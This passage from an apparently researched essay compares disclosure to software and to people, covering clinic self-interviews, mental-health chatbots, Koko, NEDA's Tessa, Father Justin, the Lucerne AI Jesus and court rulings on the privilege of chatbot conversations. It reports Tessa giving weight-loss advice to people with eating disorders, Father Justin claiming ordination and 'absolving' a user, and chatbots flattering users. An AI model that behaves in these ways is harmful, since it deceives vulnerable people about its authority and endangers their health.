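Patients may disclose more in computer interviews partly because the list of questions is fixed. In a trial with 2,351 patients at two London clinics, some patients typed their own answers, some answered a member of staff who used a computer, and some had a traditional interview on paper. The two computer groups reported risky behaviour at about the same rate, and both reported more than the paper group. One of the computer groups was talking to a person, so privacy can't explain the whole increase. The patients who typed their own answers were also less likely than the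 paper group to get an HIV test.

The Melbourne Sexual Health Centre is one of the few clinics that have used such a system for long. Vodstrcil, Hocking and colleagues (2011) studied it in *Computer Assisted Self Interviewing in a Sexual Health Clinic*. Patients gave their details at a terminal, answered questions about sex and drugs, and then saw a nurse. The system printed a summary on a sticker for the patient's file. Patients could decline by closing the screen or walking away, and 78% of those eligible completed the questions.

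The 14,190 patients who completed them rarely used the option to decline a question. No more than 4.4% declined any single question, except that 8.9% of men who had sex with men declined to say how many casual male partners they had had. Among those with HIV, 14 of 41 declined that question. They may have expected blame for having many partners, and they knew the clinic would link their answers to their names.

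The sticker also showed how many questions the patient had declined to answer, so a nurse could see that there was something the patient would not type and raise it in person. A form that forces an answer hides this, because a patient who wants to keep a secret has to lie.

During one week the clinic asked patients what they thought. About half preferred the computer, 18% preferred a clinician and the rest didn't mind. Around a quarter admitted that only some of their answers had been accurate. Dishonest or careless answers were therefore still common without a human asking the questions, though these patients might not have been more truthful in person.

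A few months before this survey, thieves had stolen all ten laptops that ran the questionnaire, leaving the clinic without the system for four months. Vodstrcil and colleagues compared consultations with and without it and found that they took about the same time. The answers were stored on the clinic's main server, so the theft did not necessarily expose them, but a patient might understandably worry about a leak as well as a clinician's disapproval.

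### A chatbot for referring oneself to therapy

NHS Talking Therapies, England's free public programme for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves, usually online. Some services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites, which asks the intake questions in conversation instead of on a form. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, which some of the chatbot's developers co-wrote, it also asks about symptoms and attaches all the answers to the referral record for a clinician to read.

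In a 2024 paper covering about 129,400 patients, Habicht and colleagues compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that kept an online form. They matched the services on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, then counted referrals in the three months before and after the chatbot was introduced. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the services with the chatbot, and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives the details.

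| Referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | +17.5% | +6.0% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary people | +179% | −5% |

The published figure for the overall rise is 15%, but dividing the increase of 5,380 by the earlier total gives 17.5%. The 15% may come from dividing by the later total instead. If the chatbot services had grown only as fast as the matched ones, they would have received about 32,520 referrals over the three months, about 3,550 fewer than they did, or about 250 fewer per service.

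Nonbinary people had the largest percentage increase, but a rise of 179% can come from a small starting number, as it would if the count went from 50 people to about 140. The rise could also come partly from record-keeping. If the chatbot made it easier than the old form to give one's gender as nonbinary, the recorded number would rise even if the same people applied. The increases among Asian and Black patients are harder to explain by record-keeping.

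The researchers didn't randomly assign services to use the chatbot. A service that buys new software may also be redesigning its website, advertising or reaching out to local communities, and any of these could bring in more patients, including more from minority groups. Matching services on past referrals and waiting times can't remove this problem. Over just three months, the chatbot's novelty could also have raised referrals. The researchers counted referrals, so they can't show that anyone told the chatbot more than they would have told a form or a person.

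People's wish to avoid a human is not enough to explain the rise, because the matched services used online forms, which involve no human either. Some patients did say they liked this about the chatbot. Habicht and colleagues sorted 42,332 comments that patients left after using it, and "human-free" was one of four positive themes. If the chatbot has an advantage over a form, it may be that it is easier to use, or that its sympathetic replies keep people going to the end.

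The comments also suggest that different groups valued different things. People from gender minorities were more likely than men and women to mention the absence of a human. Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to say that the chatbot had made them realise they needed treatment. Their main obstacle may have been doubt about whether their problem was serious enough, rather than fear of a person's reaction. However, the comments are weak evidence because they averaged only 51 characters, or about ten words, according to The Mental Elf.

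Habicht and colleagues ran a separate randomised experiment in which people rated the chatbot above both an ordinary form and an interactive chatbot without AI. Randomisation addresses the concern that services that chose to adopt the chatbot may have differed from those that did not. However, the participants only imagined referring themselves, and they rated how pleasant the software was to use.

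Waiting times did not differ significantly between the two sets of services, so the extra referrals did not appear to delay care for others. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, nevertheless warned in a commentary against forgetting people who cannot or will not refer themselves online, such as those with severe symptoms or without internet access (summarised in Wigmore, *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*). A service that moved staff from its phone line to its website could lose these people even as its total referrals grew.

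### Language models that take a history

Older clinic computers asked fixed questions. A language model can follow up on an answer. If a patient reports drinking "a few glasses", for example, it might ask how large the glasses are. Researchers have begun to test such systems on real patients, but mostly to see whether the systems are safe and save time.

The largest trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, involved 2,069 patients at two health centres in China who were waiting to see specialists. One group used a chatbot called PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third didn't use it. PreA took each patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used PreA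 alone also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of such systems, adds that patients spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA. They therefore spent longer answering questions in total (about 6.6 minutes instead of 4.4), but less time with a person. A shorter appointment might be welcome for a rash, but someone who needs a few minutes to work up to mentioning her drinking could lose her chance, unless she had already told the chatbot.

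The trial doesn't show whether patients would disclose sensitive information to PreA, because it measured ease of communication, not how much they disclosed. Relatives and carers could also use PreA on a patient's behalf, and some things are harder to disclose through a husband than to a doctor. Patients who had help from staff did about as well as those who used PreA alone, but they were assigned to their groups at random, so the result doesn't show what would happen if patients could choose a person.

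In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients typed to AMIE, a medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Patients were very satisfied and their attitudes to AI improved, but the study had no comparison group. The supervisors kept patients safe but may have made them less candid, since people in the virtual interviewer experiments were more afraid of judgement when they thought someone was watching. If services have to supervise medical chatbots this way and tell patients so, they may lose some of the privacy that makes people confide in software.

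Another approach leaves the patient in charge of what the doctor learns. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment and write a prioritized list of questions. The study had 802 US participants. Among the 460 who answered a later survey, 73.8% of those who used the chatbot felt prepared, about 17 percentage points more than in the control group. The drinker could use something like this to decide how to raise the subject, then cross it off the list if she lost her nerve. Tan and colleagues leave the question of what patients say in the appointment to future research.

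None of these studies gave patients a simple choice between telling the software and telling a person. The Melbourne clinic, fifteen years earlier, came closest because its patients could walk away from the computer and still see a nurse.

Clinics also find it hard to offer anonymity. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the 1,287 people they surveyed in the UK were comfortable with the idea of giving sensitive information to a sexual health chatbot, but that anonymity was key. A chatbot can tell an anonymous person to get tested, but it can't put her answers in her medical file, so she would have to disclose everything again to be treated.

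### Koko's AI-drafted replies

In the clinics, patients could see that they were using software, and a professional usually took over afterwards. Three American support services had problems when people couldn't see that software was involved or when no professional took over.

Koko is a non-profit network where people write anonymously about their troubles and other users reply. In October 2022, it began letting those helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit or send unchanged. About 4,000 people received about 30,000 of these messages. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, reported on Twitter in January 2023 that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. Koko had dropped the feature anyway. Morris wrote that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty", and that the feature stopped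 working once people learned a machine had helped.

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that the helpers had chosen to use the AI, and that each message included a note that a bot had helped write it. Critics still objected that Koko had run an experiment on vulnerable people without seeking their consent or an independent ethics review. Recipients who disliked the idea could skip the message, but by then they had written about their troubles to what they thought was a network of people.

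The label effect fits Morris's account, since people value even a human's message less when they suspect AI helped write it. But Koko published no figures showing that ratings fell when recipients noticed the note. If they had read the note before rating the messages, the high ratings would be evidence against his account. The episode is better evidence about consent than about what recipients wanted. Someone who writes to a peer network may mainly want to know that another person has thought about her problem, and a helper who presses "send" on an AI draft may have thought about it very little.

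### The eating disorders helpline and Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, had run a helpline for more than twenty years, with a few paid staff and a large group of volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, managers told them the helpline would close. NEDA would offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. NEDA said that the helpline was hearing from more people in crisis than its volunteers could safely handle, and that Tessa was a separate programme, not a replacement.

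Staff and users of the helpline objected to losing the people who answered it. Tessa was openly a chatbot, so nobody could say they had mistaken it for a person. But those who had contacted the helpline to speak to a human, perhaps one who had recovered from the same illness, could no longer do so there, however good the software was.

The software then failed as well. At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had previously had an eating disorder, published weight-loss advice from Tessa. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days, just before the helpline was due to close, and was left with neither the software nor the helpline.

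In a randomised trial with 700 women, Tessa had reduced worries about weight and shape. But researchers had designed it to prevent eating disorders in women at risk, whereas many people who contacted the helpline were already ill. The tested version also gave only replies that its designers had written in advance, and Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since added generative AI. NEDA said it had not known about this, while Cass said its contract with NEDA allowed it. Although the trial was sound, it could not show that Tessa was a safe substitute for a helpline.

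### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line connects people who text it with trained human volunteers. In January 2022, however, Politico reported that the charity had been sharing data from these conversations with Loris, a customer service software company it had set up and partly owned. Loris used what it learned from the data to help companies' staff deal with upset customers.

The charity said that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms. An automatic first message linked to those terms, which included a notice that the charity might share data. Critics answered that someone thinking about suicide will not study terms of service before asking for help, and that few people would guess that a conversation with a crisis volunteer could help a company handle complaints. They also doubted that removing names is enough, since the details of a crisis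 can identify the person. A former volunteer had campaigned against the practice for months. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement three days after the report appeared and asked Loris to delete the data.

There is no public evidence that the sharing exposed any texter. In privacy calculus terms, the chance of a leak may have been small. But many of the objections were to how the data was used, because people had disclosed something to get help and the charity had also used it for a business. A texter who avoided ChatGPT because she didn't want a company to have her words had no reason to expect this from a volunteer. Choosing a human listener did not protect her from what the organisation did with the record.

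### How crisis lines use AI now

Most of the AI that crisis lines are known to use supports volunteers and does not reply to people in crisis. Crisis Text Line, for example, has for years used machine learning to move the texters who seem to be in the most danger to the front of the queue. The Trevor Project, a US crisis service for young LGBTQ people, has also used a simulated young person to train volunteers since 2021.

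Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, list other uses that services are exploring, such as assessing suicide risk, identifying what a conversation is about, monitoring how volunteers respond and reminding them of steps they have missed. How widely crisis lines use them is unknown. The paper is a plan for a review, published in August 2026, with 3,380 studies to screen and results due by winter 2027.

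It is also unclear whether any crisis line lets an AI answer people directly. Crawford and colleagues name no such use, and the "artificial volunteer" that Shout's workers discussed in 2024 was hypothetical. The review may settle the question, because it will record whether each system acts alone or under a person's control. But it will leave out chatbots with no link to a crisis line, which make up most of the AI that people in distress now talk to.

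AI-drafted replies would be harder for a texter to detect than a chatbot or a triage system. If a texter asked, a volunteer sending AI drafts could truthfully say she was not a robot, and the texter would still not know whether she had written the replies herself.

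## Religious confession and spiritual advice

In Catholic confession, the words of absolution have no effect unless a priest says them, whereas a reply from a crisis line may be useful even if an AI drafted it.

### What a priest does in confession

In Catholic confession, the penitent must be sorry for her sins and tell them to a priest. He may ask questions or give advice, and he sets a penance, such as saying prayers or making up for some harm. He then gives absolution with a formula that includes the words "I absolve you from your sins". Catholics believe that God forgives her through this act. The Church's Code of Canon Law allows only a priest to give absolution, and he needs the Church's permission to hear confessions. A chatbot could take in every sin and reproduce the whole formula, but under this law it could not absolve the penitent because it is not a priest.

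The seal of confession forbids a priest to reveal what he heard, even to prevent a crime. A priest who directly breaks it incurs automatic excommunication. Secular law often protects conversations with clergy too, but the seal binds the priest even where the law doesn't. An AI company's privacy policy is a much weaker promise, since the company can rewrite it.

Long before the internet, Catholic confession met some of Suler's conditions for disinhibition. The penitent can speak through a grille that hides her face, and can go to a parish where nobody knows her. She also has a reason to be thorough that chatbot users don't have. Catholics must confess every serious sin they remember, and deliberately hiding one makes the confession invalid.

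The seal also limits how much the priest can help. If the woman who drinks a bottle of wine most evenings confessed to harm she had done while drunk, he could absolve her and urge her to see a doctor, but he couldn't phone the doctor himself.

### Church rulings on AI and the sacraments

On 30 September 2026 the German Bishops' Conference stated that AI will not administer sacraments in the Catholic Church. Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus* quotes Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich, who said that sacraments happen only between one human and another, "and never between human and machine". This changed nothing for confession, since canon law already required a priest. But Marx's principle also covers baptism, which anyone may perform in an emergency, even a non-Christian, so a rule about priests would not by itself exclude a machine from baptising.

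The Vatican had taken a similar position on earlier technology. Its 2002 document *The Church and Internet* stated that "there are no sacraments on the Internet". In 2011 a Vatican spokesman said that a smartphone app could help Catholics prepare for confession but could not replace the priest.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) addresses the broader relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, summarise it as warning against putting an artefact in God's place, and add that Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on AI as an oracle. Both warnings concern misplaced faith, not who can absolve sins.

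Pope Leo refused to let anyone build an AI version of himself that would give people a personal audience, as he told the journalist Elise Ann Allen in an interview published in September 2025. But he evidently doesn't want the Church to avoid digital technology. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting human beings in the age of AI, which describes the internet as a new continent ripe for evangelisation, according to *Catholic AI* (Shiner, 2026). The chairman of the German bishops presented the encyclical in *Würdigung der Enzyklika „Magnifica humanitas“* (Wilmer, 2026).

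### Confession without a priest

The Catholic objection to a machine hearing confession depends on the priest's power to absolve. Many other believers confess without a priest, and for them a human listener serves a different purpose or no purpose at all.

Jews confess sins against God directly to God. On Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, the congregation recites a confession together in the plural, so nobody has to single herself out. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, teaches that Yom Kippur does not atone for a wrong against another person until the wrongdoer has appeased the person she hurt. The medieval jurist Maimonides added that if the injured person refuses to forgive her, the wrongdoer should return with three of that person's friends, and try up to three times.

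Suppose the drinker once drove her children home after drinking. An AI could help her write an apology, but it can't forgive her on the family's behalf. She would need to tell her former husband, among others, and he is the person most likely to use the admission against her in court.

Muslims likewise repent directly to God and make amends to anyone they have wronged. In a well-known saying, Muhammad criticises people who tell others about their own sins after God has kept them hidden. A Muslim who follows this teaching may have a religious reason not to confess to either an imam or a chatbot.

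Most Protestants confess to God in private prayer or together in church, though Lutherans also kept voluntary private confession to a pastor. The German pastor Dietrich Bonhoeffer argued in *Life Together* (1939) for confessing to a fellow Christian. He suspected that people who confess only to God are often confessing to themselves and forgiving themselves, a self-deception that is harder to keep up in front of another person.

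Bharath (2026) reports in *Need spiritual guidance?* that researchers worry AI often agrees with users when spiritual growth requires challenging questions.

Alcoholics Anonymous has a spiritual programme, though it is not a church. The fifth of its twelve steps, published in 1939, asks members to admit their wrongs "to God, to ourselves, and to another human being". A member could practise on a chatbot but would still have to tell a person.

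A human listener can also make things worse. Bharath describes a family in Chennai, India, who had lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash. A prominent guru told her mother that karma had caused the death. The family then turned to AI chatbots, which the woman's aunt found easier because ChatGPT "is not judging you". The family seems to have rejected the first guru's response without giving up on human gurus, whom Hindus traditionally consider necessary for liberation from the cycle of rebirth. They have since found a compassionate guru, though his time is limited.

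### Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay-run Californian organisation that explains and defends Catholic belief, launched an AI character called Father Justin. The organisation's IT director was "confident that our users will not mistake the AI for a human being", according to America (2024).

Deseret News (2024) reports that one woman used the words that begin a Catholic confession, and that the character "absolved" her at the end of the exchange. The character told another user that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could perform marriages.

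Within days, Catholic Answers replaced Father Justin with a lay character called Justin, Catholic News Agency reports. Church Times quotes the organisation's president, Christopher Check, as saying that users had criticised the choice of a priest, which was meant to convey knowledge and authority. Deseret News notes that he did not mention the absolution. It may still have contributed to the decision.

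Someone could know that the program was software and still believe it had forgiven her with the Church's authority, because a Catholic organisation had presented it as a priest. She might then see no need to go to a real priest. Even if the IT director was right that nobody would take the program for a human, an AI label doesn't prevent this mistake, which is about what the program has the power to do.

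Users can be unsure what they are talking to. According to *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession*, the chief executive of ChatwithGod told the New York Times that users most often ask, "Is this actually God I am talking to?"

### An AI Jesus in a confessional

In late August 2024, St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, opened an art installation called *Deus in Machina*. A visitor entered one side of a confessional and spoke through the latticed window to a moving image of Jesus on a screen. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies, drawing on Bible passages. After a set number of exchanges, the figure ended the conversation with a prayer or blessing.

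Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues, in *Deus in Machina*, report about 900 conversations in two months. Visitors were clearly told that this was not a confession and that they should not mention anything that could identify them. Software also removed certain identifying words from what they said before GPT-4o received it, and in the final version visitors had to press a consent button after hearing how the system handled their data. heise online's *Art experiment* describes the warning more broadly, as a request not to disclose any private information. That request would discourage far more disclosures, such as "I drink a bottle of wine most evenings," which is private but identifies nobody.

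The setting, however, invited people to confide. The Common Reader's *What Happens When an AI Jesus Steps in for the Clergy* reports that the figure often asked, "What is troubling your heart today?", and that visitors answered. FOX 13 News' *AI Jesus* lists true love, the afterlife, war, the existence of God and sexual abuse in the Catholic Church among the topics they raised. People could discuss any of these without revealing anything about themselves. Haslbauer and colleagues kept anonymised transcripts but had not fully analysed them when they wrote their paper, so it is not yet clear how much people confided in the 900 conversations.

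ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine* reports that visitors often came out moved or deep in thought. Others complained that the answers lacked depth. According to MadameNoire, nearly 300 visitors filled in questionnaires, about one for every three conversations. People who disliked the experience may have been less likely to stay and answer.

Before the exhibition, Haslbauer and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 18 people, using an earlier, voice-only version in an ordinary room. One participant called it a "more profound interaction than with some people", while another thought the system "should not replace a real person".

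Visitors to the chapel could talk with both the AI and a human. After speaking with the AI, people often wanted to discuss the conversation further, and a theologian was often present and talked with them.

### Who asks AI for spiritual advice

In November 2025, the research company Barna and Gloo, which sells technology to churches, surveyed 1,514 US adults. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. The figure was 34% among practising Christians, 39% in Generation Z and 44% among Millennials.

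Of the practising Christians, 48% said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of the 442 Protestant pastors in a separate survey. Yet 72% of these Christians worried about AI replacing spiritual leaders, compared with 63% of the pastors.

People can trust AI without using it this way. Barna also found that asking about faith ranked near the bottom of practising Christians' uses of AI. About 5% of queries in a public set of millions of chatbot conversations were religious, according to Douglas Jacoby's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, a repost of an Economist article. Many of these may be requests for information, which need not involve disclosing anything. For example, one Muslim woman in the article often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts.

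In two studies, Zheng and colleagues asked 695 US adults how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked AI more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The main explanation was that religious people seek more moral advice in general, including from family and friends. They were no more afraid of other people's judgement than less religious participants, so that fear can't explain the link.

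In the second study, the link was stronger among people who had easier access to other sources of advice. This suggests that religious people tend to consult AI alongside humans, though asking whether a lie is ever justified is very different from admitting to one.

*Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) reports a survey of readers of the magazine U.S. Catholic, who were asked whether they would feel comfortable telling a chatbot something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor. Only 16% agreed and 72% disagreed, including 63% who disagreed strongly. The readers chose to take part, so they don't represent Catholics in general. Many presumably knew that the seal of confession forbids priests to reveal what they hear, which gave them one less reason to prefer a chatbot.

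People give some of the same reasons for turning to AI for spiritual advice as they do for mental health. One is the fear of burdening others. In the New York Times report, a 61-year-old woman from Ohio explained that "you don't want to disturb your pastor at three in the morning". A priest, Mike Schmitz, told the newspaper he worried that what people confide to a chatbot might one day become accessible to others (Creative Collaboration, 2025).

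An AI may also overlook the religious side of a question. Researchers from four religious universities tested 27 language models on 150 questions about subjects such as grief, addiction and marriage, and found that the models often left religion out, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). The researchers want models to recognise when religious help is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. A Catholic who asks how to live with guilt, for example, might want a reminder that she can go to confession.

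In September 2026 the National Catholic Reporter covered a report on people who look to AI for guidance on relationships, morality, grief and the meaning of life. In *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance*, Barone writes that experts warn of emotional dependency. If they are right, the risk probably falls mostly on the "small but devoted group" of spiritual users that DeRose (2026) describes in *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*. In Lucerne, most visitors came only once, but the few who kept coming back often seemed to be looking for connection.

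None of these studies compares what people confess to clergy with what they tell an AI. Researchers could hardly observe what people disclose in Catholic confession, because the seal forbids the priest to reveal what he heard and canon law punishes anyone who records a confession. They could ask penitents afterwards, but would have to rely on their accounts of what they had admitted. A feasible experiment would randomly assign volunteers to discuss something they regret with a chaplain or an AI, outside the sacrament and with consent to recording. Even then, the volunteers would know that the conversation was not secret and that neither listener would absolve them.

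## Legal advice, admissions and who can be made to reveal them

A priest must keep the seal of confession whatever a court orders, but most other people must reveal a secret they've heard if a court demands it, unless it is covered by privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence. Privilege matters to the woman who drinks a bottle of wine most evenings, because her former husband could ask a family court for almost anything she has said or written about her drinking.

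### How privilege works

Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, applied the usual US test for privilege between lawyer and client, which has three conditions:

1. The client and the lawyer are communicating with each other.
2. They intend the communication to be confidential, and they keep it confidential.
3. The purpose is to get or give legal advice.

If the drinker tells a lawyer who is advising her on custody how much she drinks in the evenings, she meets all three conditions. If she brings her sister along for company, she may fail the second. She can also lose the privilege later by telling other people what she and her lawyer discussed, which is called waiver. Privilege protects the conversation but not the facts, so her former husband's lawyer can still ask her under oath how much she drinks.

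The rules for other listeners vary by state. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists in federal courts, and every state has some privilege for clergy.

| Listener | Purpose the conversation must have | What can end the protection | Duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer | Legal advice | The client tells others, or wants help with a crime or fraud | Most states let lawyers warn of likely death or serious injury, and some require it |
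| Therapist | Diagnosis or treatment | The patient makes her own mental health an issue in the case | Must report suspected child abuse, and in many states must act on serious threats to others |
| Clergy | Spiritual guidance | The person tells others | Varies by state, and many states exempt confession |
| Friend | No purpose qualifies | There is no protection to lose | Usually none, though some states require every adult to report child abuse |

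Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, pointed out that many people would miss their mother's advice more than a therapist's, yet no privilege covered talks with a mother. Talks with the drinker's oldest friend aren't privileged either. Even the therapist's privilege may not help much in a custody case, because states differ on whether a parent who seeks custody puts her own mental health at issue.

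One reason some people avoid confiding in a human is that the listener may have to report what they say. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed people who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had avoided asking someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it. The survey missed anyone who had stayed away from the hotline out of the same fear. Drinking in the evenings may not amount to child abuse, but if the drinker told a therapist that she had driven drunk with her children in the car, the therapist might have to report her.

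### Applying the test to a chatbot

Suppose the drinker asks a chatbot whether a court could take her children away because she drinks. The chatbot isn't a lawyer, and the company that runs it stores what she types, so the conversation probably isn't privileged. Forwarding it to her lawyer afterward wouldn't make it privileged.

In 2025, Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, learned that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner*, his lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

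Rakoff rejected the claim. He thought Claude not being a lawyer was reason enough, but he also found that the conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train Claude on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He said the purpose of the conversations was a harder question. Heppner's lawyers said he had been preparing to talk to them, but Rakoff held that the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any.

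The absence of a lawyer is the strongest of these reasons. Claude's disclaimer is weaker evidence, because it came in reply to a question from the government, not in Heppner's own conversations. The privacy policy may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Email companies store messages and hand them over when the law requires it, yet people don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Rakoff would presumably answer that Anthropic's policy allowed disclosure even without a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence).

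A client who shares her lawyer's advice with an AI can even lose the privilege that protected it. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he had waived the privilege. By this reasoning, if the drinker pasted her lawyer's email into a chatbot to ask what it meant, her former husband might be able to get the email.

Rakoff said the result might differ if lawyers direct the client to use the AI, since the AI might then count as the lawyers' agent. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that using AI always waives privilege. According to the National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), Heppner used a consumer version of Claude. A business version with a contractual promise of confidentiality might have weakened the argument based on the privacy policy.

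A jury convicted Heppner on 7 May 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503*, 2025). The court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, 2026). An appeal would not necessarily challenge the ruling on Claude.

### Rulings that protected AI conversations

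On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a Michigan judge refused to make Sohyon Warner disclose her use of ChatGPT in her lawsuit against the company Gilbarco. Warner had no lawyer, and Gilbarco had demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit.

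Work-product protection is harder to waive than privilege, which a person can lose by telling almost any outsider. A person waives work-product protection only by giving the material to an opponent or disclosing it in a way likely to get it into an opponent's hands. Patti added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". Patti had other grounds for refusing Gilbarco's request, including that it came too late and that the material was irrelevant.

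In the same order, Patti required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, and Warner does not seem to have objected. Gilbarco could therefore obtain what she had told human professionals, but not what she had typed to ChatGPT about the case. Patti was protecting her preparation for the lawsuit, not her private troubles, so the order doesn't make a chatbot a safer confidant.

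Three more courts reached similar results:

- In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, also protected the AI use of a man without a lawyer. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) notes that he still had to reveal which AI tool he used.
- In Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman read a businessman's ChatGPT conversations privately before protecting them, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) adds that his side had to list which of the case's documents it had shared with ChatGPT.
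- In New York, Judge Rhonda Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, cancelled a subpoena that would have made OpenAI hand over the prompts, uploads and replies of a defendant without a lawyer.

These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they appear to, because none of them held that a chatbot can take the lawyer's place in attorney-client privilege. The judges disagree about whose work the work product doctrine protects. Rakoff held that it protects lawyers' thinking, so a client who works on his own gets no protection. The other judges held that it also protects the work of the people who are suing or being sued. Part of the difference comes from the rules themselves. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, points out that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", not only by or for a lawyer.

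The judges also disagree about how much privacy a user can expect. Dominguez Braswell thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from an AI tool, even knowing that a company collects the data. Lawyers have since argued over whether a chatbot is a tool or a participant in a conversation. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) fits AI into existing privilege law as a tool, though the firm was representing Heppner when it published this. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on the ground that the AI takes part in a conversation. Typing into a chatbot reveals nothing to anyone if the chatbot is like a notepad, but it counts as telling somebody if the chatbot is more like a person in the room. People who confide in a chatbot because it answers them are using it more like a person.

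By December 2026, self-represented people had won protection fairly consistently, in a string of cases described by the New England Biz Law Update (2026). But trial judges made all of these rulings, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow them. Copeman, in *US Courts Find Privilege Applies to Use of Public AI Tools*, considers the Michigan and Colorado decisions more flexible about confidentiality than other recent US and UK cases.

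Work product protection also offers the drinker very little. If she represented herself in a custody case and used a chatbot to draft her arguments, a judge might protect the drafts. The protection would not cover the sensitive disclosure her former husband would most like to read. She made it two years earlier, when nobody was planning a lawsuit and she wanted to know whether she was an alcoholic.

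### Other ways a disclosure can travel

The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), describes "a growing number of Americans" whose private chatbot conversations have become public in court. These conversations can come from the user's devices, as Heppner's did, or from the chatbot company.

A lawsuit between strangers can expose a user's conversations too. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order lasted until that September, and people who had relied on deletion lost control of their data. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. As with Crisis Text Line's data, the details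 that remain may still identify someone.

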